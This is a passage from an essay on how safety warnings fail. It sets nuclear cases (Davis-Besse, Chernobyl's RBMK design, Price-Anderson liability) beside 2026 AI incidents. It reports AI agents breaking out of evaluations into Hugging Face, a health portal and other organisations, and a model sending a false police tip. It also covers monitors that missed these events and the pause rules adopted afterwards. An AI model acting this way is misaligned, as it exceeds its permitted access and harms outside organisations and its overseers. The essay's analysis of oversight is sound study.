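| Reported | Yes, in several memos | Yes, at least to staff on call | Yes |
| Understood | By a few engineers | Not fully | By the senders |
| Reached someone with authority | Yes, but no manager took charge | Not the leaders handling the July outage | Yes |
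| Acted on | No | Too late for Hugging Face | No |

The Davis-Besse memos and the signs at OpenAI failed to prompt action at much the same point. A few people had the important information, but the people making decisions saw a narrower technical problem. In the first case it was an operator who had followed his training, and in the second it was a service that needed rebuilding. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy describes both. The employees' emails, by contrast, reached executives, who did not act on them because they preferred to keep to the release schedule.

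A warning stays useful for longer in nuclear power than in AI. Babcock & Wilcox had 18 months between the two stuck valves, and the danger did not grow while its managers exchanged memos. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first signs and the break-in, and during that time the agents kept working and finding new ways into other systems. But everyone who needed to hear about the agents in May worked for OpenAI, whereas Dunn's advice had to get from a manufacturer to its customers.

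### The other companies' disclosures

OpenAI's announcement set off a series of others, which Ortutay, in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists with their dates. The delay between an incident and its publication varied a good deal:

| Incident | Date | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | 10 days |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
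| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
| Google model breaks into three companies | May | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |

Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the intrusion into the health portal himself and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

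Each delay includes the time a company took to find out and the time it then took to tell anyone, and only the second could be concealment. Anthropic's main disclosure suggests that finding out can take most of the time. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations. It published the result on 30 July, nine days after that announcement. None of the three organisations had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests, and said it had seen no sign of a model pursuing its own goal.

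Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Irregular had also run Meta's and Google's tests. Babcock & Wilcox's customers were in a similar position, since a fault at one supplier could affect several companies that had no reason to share information with each other. If Google or Irregular had understood the May incidents and made them public at the time, other developers would have had a reason to check their own tests before July.

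No law required most of this. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the European Union's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the hacking either, because OpenAI never released it.

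American nuclear plants had to report events like the one at Davis-Besse, so the NRC had the facts, but it lacked the staff to analyse them. An AI regulator may never receive the facts about comparable events.

### Gofman and Tamplin at the AEC

John Gofman, a physician and chemist, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, studied the health effects of radiation at the AEC's laboratory in Livermore, California. In 1969 another scientist claimed that fallout from bomb tests had caused about 400,000 infant deaths. Tamplin checked the claim and put the figure at no more than about 4,000. AEC officials liked his criticism of the larger number, but he refused their request to leave his own estimate out of the article and publish it separately in a specialist journal.

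Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. The AEC allowed plants to expose the general public to an average of 0.17 rads of radiation a year. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received that dose, it would eventually cause up to 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year. They called for a limit at least ten times lower. The AEC replied that plants actually released far less radiation than the limit allowed and could never expose the whole population to that dose.

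Gofman and Tamplin said that the AEC and the laboratory then punished them. Tamplin lost most of his research staff. Gofman lost his funding for work on chromosomes and cancer, and he left the laboratory in 1973. The laboratory and the AEC attributed the cuts to budgets and the quality of the work.

The two men were partly right. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that if the whole population received the permitted dose, about 6,000 people a year would probably die, within a range of 3,000 to 15,000. That was a fraction of the two men's estimate, but the committee agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high. The AEC had already proposed much stricter limits on what plants could release. It's hard to tell how far the two men had influenced the proposal, since Minnesota had also been demanding tighter limits. But the AEC did move towards their position while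 they were losing their staff and money.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out what each of them said about the reasons:

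- Balesni said a manager or representative told him on his final call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Korbak said he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her work, she said, and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

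Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leadership.

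Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes their letter, which cites reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. Using disappearing messages is consistent with a leak, but also with three people wanting to talk privately with a colleague in their field. The representatives also complain that OpenAI did not mention the two employees' emails when it answered an earlier inquiry in August.

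Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have a real rule about confidential information and enforce it more readily against people who annoy management. Whatever the motive, if other employees can't tell what their colleagues did wrong, they are safest talking less to outsiders, and some warnings will then stop at the second step.

### Legal protection for people who give warnings

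Nuclear workers in the United States have had federal protection against retaliation since November 1978, when Congress added it to the law that created the NRC. AI workers have no equivalent protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking any law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little help. The same year, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

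California's SB 53 now gives employees of large developers some whistleblower protection. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support the bill and identifies restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the problem the bill should fix. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). The bill had not left its committee by June 2026.

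According to Legisletter, the bill covers warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss. METR and Redwood Research are none of these, so if OpenAI did dismiss people for talking to outside evaluators, the bill might not have helped them.

### Suppression, neglect and overload

A warning is suppressed when someone with power tries to stop it or punishes the person who gives it. Soviet officials suppressed warnings when they classified earlier RBMK failures. The AEC's treatment of Gofman and Tamplin looks like a milder case, and the dismissals at OpenAI may or may not count as suppression.

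In the other cases, decision-makers mostly ignored or overrode warnings rather than suppressing them. Babcock & Wilcox's managers neglected Dunn's memos, but they let him write what he liked and nobody threatened his job, so a whistleblower law would have made no difference. OpenAI's executives apparently acted more deliberately, weighing the employees' request against the release date and keeping the date. The AEC made a similar choice when it granted the Fermi permit.

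A third problem is overload, which can cause even people who want to listen to miss important warnings. The NRC received thousands of reports a year from nuclear plants and had no good way to pick out the ones that mattered. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If models often do something slightly alarming, staff on call have to decide quickly which case is different. A better way to sort incidents might help them with this, which whistleblower protections won't do.

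### How many warnings came to nothing

After an accident, it's easy to find the memo that predicted it and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a little-known war between British and Gurkha forces. He told different groups of readers different outcomes. Each group tended to rate the outcome it was told as more likely than readers who were told none did, even when he asked the group to answer as if it didn't know the outcome.

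Correcting for this means counting the warnings that were not followed by an accident. Minarick and Kukielka did so for American nuclear power in a 1982 study for the NRC, which sorted about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They identified 169 as significant precursors to a severe accident, or about one report in 115. Fuel melted in only one of the 169.

An official in 1978 who treated every report as a coming disaster would therefore have been wrong almost every time. But 169 precursors in roughly 400 reactor-years is only about one every two and a half years per reactor, and a modest staff could have studied each of those carefully. It would have been harder to find them among the other 19,000 reports. Minarick and Kukielka sorted the reports after Three Mile Island, when they knew much better what to look for.

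The record of stuck valves was misleading in a similar way. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and no core had melted. If each stuck valve had the same chance, *p*, of melting a core, the chance of nine in a row without a meltdown would be (1 − *p*)⁹, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is 28 per cent. The record was therefore compatible with a risk of more than one in four each time. Davis-Besse had avoided a meltdown partly through luck, because its reactor was new and at low power rather than full power.

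Warnings look clearer in hindsight, but that is a weaker excuse for inaction when acting would have taken little money or effort. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million accident, it's worth taking when the chance of the accident is above 1 per cent. Dunn wanted a change to written instructions, which would have cost almost nothing to send, although his colleague was right to ask whether the change was safe. Stopping OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June would have meant losing some days of testing. The executives' decision about the emails was harder, because extra monitoring uses computing power and staff time for as long as the tests continue.

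For AI companies there is no equivalent of the 19,400 reports. Anthropic's review gives a rough rate for one kind of incident, about one in 47,000 runs (three in 141,006). But it does not show how often staff saw worrying behaviour that led to no incident, or how many other safety emails OpenAI's executives received in the months before July. The New York Times saw two employees' messages because something later went wrong. If executives had received 200 equally serious complaints and 198 had proved groundless, their answer would look more understandable, though still not good.

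OpenAI's estimates of what its monitors would have caught also need some caution. It wrote in August that the system it had by then would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In October it said that new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. But its investigators had used lessons from the incident to improve their monitoring for that type of behaviour. A test on last July's incident can't show how well the monitors would spot a different one, and the companies running them would also need to know how many false alarms the monitors raise.

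One way to avoid the bias is to judge warnings before anyone knows how they turn out. In a current example, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports that staff at both companies have fears about their employers' unreleased models and accuse management of putting the technology race ahead of safety. These warnings should be counted even if the models cause no serious harm.

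### When OpenAI did stop

OpenAI's response after July is the best evidence that AI companies do not simply ignore danger. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold while it ran smaller tests, at what it called significant cost. It let METR and Redwood Research examine its records and publish their own report. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, and the next day it announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models.

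Two days later OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. By the company's account, that warning completed all five steps. Researchers noticed a problem and reported it, and executives understood it and held back a product they could have sold. By then, though, OpenAI was under investigation in Alabama and had been in the news all summer. Babcock & Wilcox's managers had faced no such pressure to listen to Dunn.

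The company also changed its rules for the most severe alerts from its monitoring systems. The staff responsible now have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. They therefore need a reason to continue, whereas in June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation, much as the engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s last launch had to show that it was unsafe. But the new rule works only if a monitor raises the alert, and the two employees had been writing to say that the monitoring was inadequate.

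## Chernobyl as a combined case

Saarinen's argument rests mainly on Chernobyl, where secrecy, haste, a weak regulator and ignored warnings all affected one reactor. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later revised its explanation of the accident. The group's 1986 report, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1), mostly blamed the operators. Its 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), put more weight on the reactor's design and on the system that had approved it. INSAG-7 also reprints the findings of a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg, which describe the design faults in detail.

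### The turbine test

If a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply, its cooling pumps have no power until the diesel generators start. The RBMK's designers proposed to power the pumps during this delay with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops. The test on 26 April 1986 was meant to show that a slowing turbine could power an emergency pump for 40 to 50 seconds.

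The plant should have tested this before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, thousands of employees would have missed bonuses of up to three months' pay if managers had not signed off the unit by 31 December. Tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985 did not solve the problem.

Operators began lowering the reactor's power soon after 1 a.m. on 25 April. At 2 p.m., with the reactor at half power, the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to postpone the test. The operators had just disconnected the emergency core cooling, as the test plan required, and they left it disconnected. They resumed lowering the power at 11.10 p.m.

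At 12.28 a.m., while an operator was switching between automatic control systems, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less, compared with 3,200 at full power. After such a drop, xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core. A reactor at high power destroys xenon-135 about as fast as it forms, but after power falls, it keeps forming for hours while fewer neutrons are available to destroy it.

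To overcome the xenon, the operators pulled out more control rods, and by about 1 a.m. they had the power back up to 200 megawatts. The plan called for at least 700, but they went ahead with the test. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 of the reactor's 211 rods in the core. A calculation made after the accident put the actual figure at eight.

At 1.23.04 a.m. the operators cut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps slowed with it, but the reactor's power stayed steady for about half a minute. At 1.23.40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that Shteynberg's commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising dangerously fast. Within nine seconds, pressure was building around the core as the tubes that held the fuel burst. Steam then lifted the reactor's cover plate, which tore apart the remaining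 tubes and jammed the control rods halfway down. Explosions threw fuel and burning graphite out of the building. The reactor released large amounts of radioactive material for about nine days, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

### Why the shutdown button raised the power

The void coefficient describes how a reactor's chain reaction changes as steam bubbles, or voids, increase in its cooling water. It is negative in a light-water reactor but positive in an RBMK, where graphite slows the neutrons and the water mainly absorbs them. More boiling in an RBMK therefore leaves more neutrons to split atoms, which raises the power and boils more water. Other effects outweighed this feedback at high power, but not below about a fifth of full power.

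A small share of the neutrons from fission appear seconds late, and this delay makes a reactor slow enough to control. If a disturbance strengthens the reaction by more than that share, the neutrons released immediately can sustain the growth on their own, and the power rises too fast for any machinery to stop it. Calculations in the 1980s showed that losing all the water from an RBMK with well-used fuel would strengthen the reaction by about five times that share. The original safety analysis had concluded that the reactor would shut itself down in that case.

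The control rods had a separate fault. Each rod had an upper part that absorbed neutrons and a length of graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the space the absorber had left, so that moving the rod had a greater effect on the reaction. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there grew stronger because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. At the rods' speed of 0.4 metres a second, this took about three seconds.

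A single rod would have made little difference, but at Chernobyl most of the rods started from the top together. According to calculations that Shteynberg's commission cites, pressing the button would have strongly weakened the reaction if the core had held the equivalent of 30 rods. With 15 rods, it would have had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with seven it would have strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds. The water entering the core was also only about 3 °C below boiling, so a little extra heat near the bottom produced a lot of steam.

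The design institute responsible for the RBMK argued in 1990 that the rods could not have destroyed the fuel without another contributing cause, such as pump trouble. The institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the commission admitted that the calculations were very sensitive to small changes in the starting data. INSAG-7 calls the rods a probable decisive factor but does not settle what finally triggered the accident.

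### The decisions behind the faults

The planners at Chernobyl compared the RBMK with a gas-cooled reactor and a pressurised-water reactor. The RBMK came out worst on engineering and cost, but its equipment was the easiest to get. Two ministries approved the gas-cooled design in September 1968 and switched to the RBMK in June 1969, four years before the first large RBMK started up at Leningrad. The government had already approved a plan in 1966 for 8,000 megawatts of RBMKs by 1977. So the Soviet Union, like the American utilities, committed itself to large reactors before it had run any. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* adds that the country exported its pressurised-water reactors but built RBMKs only at home.

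Each of the main faults followed from a choice that Shteynberg's commission found in the design papers:

| Fault | Effect on 26 April | Choice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive void coefficient | Steam strengthened the reaction | The designers wanted to burn fuel for longer, which made electricity cheaper |
| Short absorbers above graphite and water | Shutdown strengthened the reaction at the bottom | A 1965 draft had seven-metre absorbers, but the designers cut most of them to five |
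| Shutdown took 18 seconds | The rods could not overtake the power surge | The designers preferred gradual power cuts, which suited the electricity grid |
| No alarm for too few rods | The reactor kept running with eight | The designers relied on operators to follow instructions |
| Weak enclosure around the core | A few burst tubes lifted the cover | The designers ruled out many tubes bursting at once |

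The commission found that the design broke nine articles of the Soviet nuclear safety regulations. The designers were supposed to list every violation for the regulator to consider. They listed none, and the regulator approved the design in 1975. Until 1984 the regulator was a division of the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was also responsible for the reactor's design. The American AEC at least had outside advisers, whose doubts about the Fermi reactor eventually became public.

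Limited understanding also contributed. Soviet engineers had poor computers, and models good enough to represent the whole RBMK core became available only shortly before the accident. But measurements at the plants had shown the void coefficient rising since the 1970s, and neither the designers nor the regulator followed them up properly.

### Leningrad in 1975 and Ignalina in 1983

On 30 November 1975, part of the core melted in the first large RBMK, at the Leningrad plant. *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post that quotes a history of the industry, counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl. The state kept them secret even from the industry's managers and operators. Officials blamed the Leningrad accident on a badly made fuel tube, but specialists privately understood that the design was at fault. In 1976 the Kurchatov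 Institute, the RBMK's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, which nobody installed before 1986.

Yusov (2024), in *Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля*, gives a senior control engineer, Mikhail Karrask, a key role in causing the Leningrad accident. Like the crew at Chernobyl, the Leningrad operators had been running with far fewer than 15 rods in the core. Two crews at different plants made the same mistake, which suggests that the reactor design made it easy.

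After Leningrad, the authorities added rules about the rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test, later described them in Nuclear Engineering International. Below 26 rods the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. But the operating procedures presented the minimum only as a way of keeping the power evenly spread, and did not explain that the shutdown system might fail without it. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer.

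Engineers discovered the rod fault by experiment in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, confirms that they also found it while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter of 23 December 1983 that a closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In a letter of 2 February 1984, translated by Forgotten Chernobyl, the chief designer described the reaction growing stronger as individual rods moved down.

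The chief designer told all the RBMK plants that he intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150. The limit never entered the operating rules, and the promised changes to the rods did not happen. According to INSAG-7, people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Even in force, the limit might not have been strict enough, since Shteynberg's commission calculated that a reactor could have met it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

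The secrecy about Leningrad looks like suppression, whereas the response to Ignalina looks more like neglect. The information about Ignalina reached people with authority, but they had not worked out how bad the consequences could be. They also had a reason not to explain the problem frankly in the operators' manual. Writing that the shutdown button worked only when enough rods were already in the core would have revealed that the design broke the safety rules.

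### Why the international account changed

Soviet experts presented their explanation in Vienna in August 1986, and the advisory group wrote INSAG-1 in the week after the meeting. It called the operators' errors and violations "the major factors contributing to the accident", while recognising that the reactor had made them much more dangerous. The group admitted that it would be surprising if so hasty a report proved correct in every detail. Six years later it had changed its view of most of the main charges:

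| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
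| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade this, though some pumps exceeded their flow limits |
| They left too few rods in the core | True, but they probably did not know the number and had not learned its real importance |

The Soviet delegation had not revealed the rod fault in Vienna. Western analysts began to suspect it when their calculations could not reproduce the power surge, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. Yet V. P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, had blamed the rods and the void coefficient within five days of the accident. He wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, on 1 May 1986 and to the country's leaders on 9 May. The institute had been the reactor's scientific manager, and in June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings that, according to Shteynberg's commission, blamed the accident entirely on staff errors.

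The Soviet emphasis on human error also suited the nuclear industry abroad. Nuclear Engineering International describes Western spokesmen endorsing it while they assured the public that such an accident could not happen at home. They had good technical grounds for saying that their reactors were different, but human error was also a convenient explanation for anyone who wanted to reassure the public.

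INSAG-7 still faulted the operators. It called some of their actions "most ill judged" and objected most strongly to their changing the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power. Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court had sentenced to ten years in prison, thought the second report was still wrong. In Nuclear Engineering International he rejected its claim that the high flow of water had made the core unstable.

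The term "safety culture" comes from these reports. INSAG-1 recommended a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement formal procedures, alongside "the necessary disciplinary measures", so the recommendation was aimed mainly at the people who run plants. In 1991 the advisory group published a separate report on safety culture, which traced it back to national law and the attitudes of senior managers. By 1992 the group was also applying the term to Soviet designers, manufacturers and regulators.

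Poor safety culture can be an empty explanation for an accident if the accident is the only evidence for it. INSAG-7 avoids this in places, for example by pointing out that the reactor ran for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. This did not contribute to the explosion, but it shows how lightly the staff took the loss of a vital safety system.

### Which single change would have prevented the accident

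Changing any one of several things might have prevented the accident. Shteynberg's commission thought it might not have happened if the test had been run at 700 megawatts, although nobody had done the calculations to check. If the grid controller had not delayed the test, the core would have been in a different state and a different shift would have run the test.

Following the rules strictly would probably have prevented the explosion that night, but it would not have made the reactor safe. The commission described a reactor running normally at full power with 26 rods in the core. An automatic power cut could leave it at 200 to 300 megawatts, and within about an hour xenon could reduce the number of rods in the core to below 15. Shutting the reactor down at that point, as the rules required, could have caused the same kind of explosion.

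Better control rods, the most obvious single repair, would have removed the fault in the shutdown button, but a large leak or a pump failure could still have set off a similar accident through the void coefficient. A faster shutdown system and more absorbers in the core would have protected against more of these possible accidents. The authorities already knew much of what was wrong, and they announced a list of such repairs less than six weeks after the accident, while officially blaming the staff.

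This record gives fairly good support for calling Chernobyl's risk "institutionally produced". Psychologists compared the plant's staff with those at other Soviet plants and found them fairly typical. Replacing the night shift with another ordinary crew would therefore have left most of the danger. Replacing one designer would not have helped much either, because the faults survived reviews by two institutes, two ministries and a regulator over more than ten years. INSAG-7 judged that an independent safety review would surely have found the design faults. Introducing such a review would have been an institutional change, and it could have led to all the technical changes.

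But the repairs also count against the strongest version of the claim. Shteynberg's commission complained in 1991 that responsibility was still divided as before, yet the modified RBMKs kept running, some for decades, without another explosion. New rods and extra absorbers removed much of the danger while the institutions changed far less. The institutions delayed these repairs until after the disaster, but the repairs worked because they changed the reactor's physics. Chance determined which of the fifteen RBMKs in service in 1986 exploded, and when.

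### The number of deaths

Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 people died within weeks from acute radiation syndrome, according to the World Nuclear Association. INSAG-1 reported 31 early deaths. The Association cites the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, which attributes about 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer to the accident, 15 of them fatal. The committee found no evidence that the radiation had any other major effect on public health.

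Estimates of the eventual total are much higher and vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries, predicted up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. A 2006 study led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. The same year, Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 fatal cancers.

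The estimates differ partly because the Forum's figure leaves out most of Europe. Researchers also disagree about the risk from very small doses. Suppose that a dose gives each of 100 million people an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying from cancer. It would kill 10,000 people, but about 20 million would die of cancer anyway, and no survey could pick out the extra deaths. Researchers have to calculate them, usually by assuming that half the dose carries half the risk, however small the dose is. Some specialists doubt that this holds for very low doses. The lack of visible evidence could therefore mean that there were almost no extra deaths or that there were many thousands.

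### Comparing the links with AI

AI developers have also continued with tests despite known problems. OpenAI's executives did so before the Hugging Face break-in to keep to their release schedule. At Chernobyl, three earlier rounds of tests had failed and the reactor was about to shut down for maintenance, so the staff had reason to finish that night. Pay and penalties at Soviet plants also favoured production over safety. AI companies are also under pressure from competitors, which the Soviet reactor ministry did not have.

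The RBMK also resembles AI agent systems in relying on a person as the last safety system. At low power, an RBMK operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, using instruments that gave a poor picture of the core. A person supervising a group of AI agents may likewise have to approve more actions than anyone can properly check. In both cases, the designer can blame that person for missing something.

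The physical faults have no close counterpart in AI. RBMK engineers could measure the rod effect, and every reactor with those rods had it. AI developers seldom have such a precise description of what is wrong with a model, or a repair they can trust, but they can usually stop a test without making things worse.

Ownership is a larger difference. One state designed, built, ran and inspected the RBMKs, and it controlled the newspapers and the courts. Volkov could write to the country's leaders, but no independent newspaper could print his letter. The court that convicted Dyatlov did not force the designers to defend their reactor. In 2026, by contrast, a newspaper published the OpenAI employees' warning, and outside evaluators examined the company's records. OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to check its own tests. Chernobyl's operators never learned what had really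 happened at Leningrad, although the same state owned both plants.

Models that a company uses but does not release are closer to the Soviet case. The same company builds the model, runs it, decides which tests it needs and can keep the results confidential. Employees can still go to the press, though, and some have.

### Predictions of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, often tells a story about the unnamed head of a leading AI company. In the version told in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the executive describes AI development as an arms race that no company can leave and only governments can stop, and he does not expect them to stop it without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell adds that the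 executive considers such a disaster the best case, because otherwise governments never step in. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports a similar remark from a summit in New Delhi.

This is a second-hand claim about politics, namely that governments will not regulate AI effectively without a disaster, and that a terrible accident would be better than losing control of AI altogether. It does not include a date or probability for the disaster, and the scale is vague. Russell's own examples include a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession, which might kill nobody directly and still do more economic damage than Chernobyl did.

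Events in 2026 partly contradict the executive. The break-ins that summer were far smaller in scale than Chernobyl, yet they led to the White House accord and several bills in Congress. But the accord is voluntary and none of those bills has become law, so he may still be right about effective regulation.

Chernobyl also gives little reason to expect that a disaster will teach governments the right lesson. The first official explanation protected the reactor's designers, and foreign experts found it plausible. Soviet engineers repaired the RBMKs anyway because some engineers already knew about the faults. After an AI disaster, the company responsible might alone have the records and expertise to explain it, and it would have a similar reason to blame whoever was supervising the model.

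## Liability, insurance and industry self-regulation

In the mid-1950s, the American companies expected to build reactors wanted to know who would pay if one contaminated a city. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, a Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without protection from liability to the public. A General Electric representative said "categorically" that the company would otherwise leave the nuclear field and stop work on its Dresden plant. Both companies were bargaining and had reason to exaggerate, but the utilities' reluctance to order plants suggests that the worry was real.

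Insurers could cover little of the risk. They normally set premiums from records of many similar losses, and use the premiums of customers who make no claims to pay those who do. There would be only a few reactors, with no accident record, and a single claim could ruin an insurer. In the spring of 1956, insurance companies formed pools to share the risk. According to the actuarial paper *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, one of these pools soon had 141 members. The pools could offer at most $60 million, less than 1 per cent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

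### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress responded on 2 September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, named after Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, reactor operators originally had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and liability for an accident was capped at the total of $560 million. Anderson had used this bill to make the AEC publish its advisers' reports and hold public hearings, so the industry got its cap partly in exchange for more openness.

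In 1975 Congress began shifting the promise to pay for nuclear accidents from the government to the industry. If an accident at a large plant cost more than its insurance covered, the owners of every large reactor would contribute up to $5 million per reactor. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty contributions of $5 million, plus the $160 million of private insurance then available, came to $560 million, and the government no longer had to cover accidents at large reactors.

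The system still works this way, with larger sums. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current limits for an accident at one reactor:

| Order of payment | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's private insurer | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Third | The same owners, through a 5 per cent surcharge | About $0.75 billion |
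| Last | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

The owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years. After a severe release they also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so people living nearby depend on this system.

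Three Mile Island has been the largest test of US nuclear liability insurance so far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

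### Whether the cap is a subsidy, and whether it weakens care

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy because it caps what reactor owners pay for the worst accidents. Its defenders reply that it guarantees victims quick payment and has cost taxpayers little. Fukushima shows that damages could far exceed the cap. According to the Congressional Research Service, damages to the public there have exceeded $90 billion, whereas the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

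The size of the subsidy depends on the likelihood of an accident whose damage exceeds the cap. Suppose such an accident does $100 billion more damage than the cap covers. If it happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the cap saves an owner an average of $1 million a year per reactor, which is small for a plant with annual electricity sales of several hundred million dollars. If it happens once in 5,000 reactor-years, the saving is $20 million. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years without such an accident, which is too short a record to rule out either rate, so the two sides can't settle the argument from experience.

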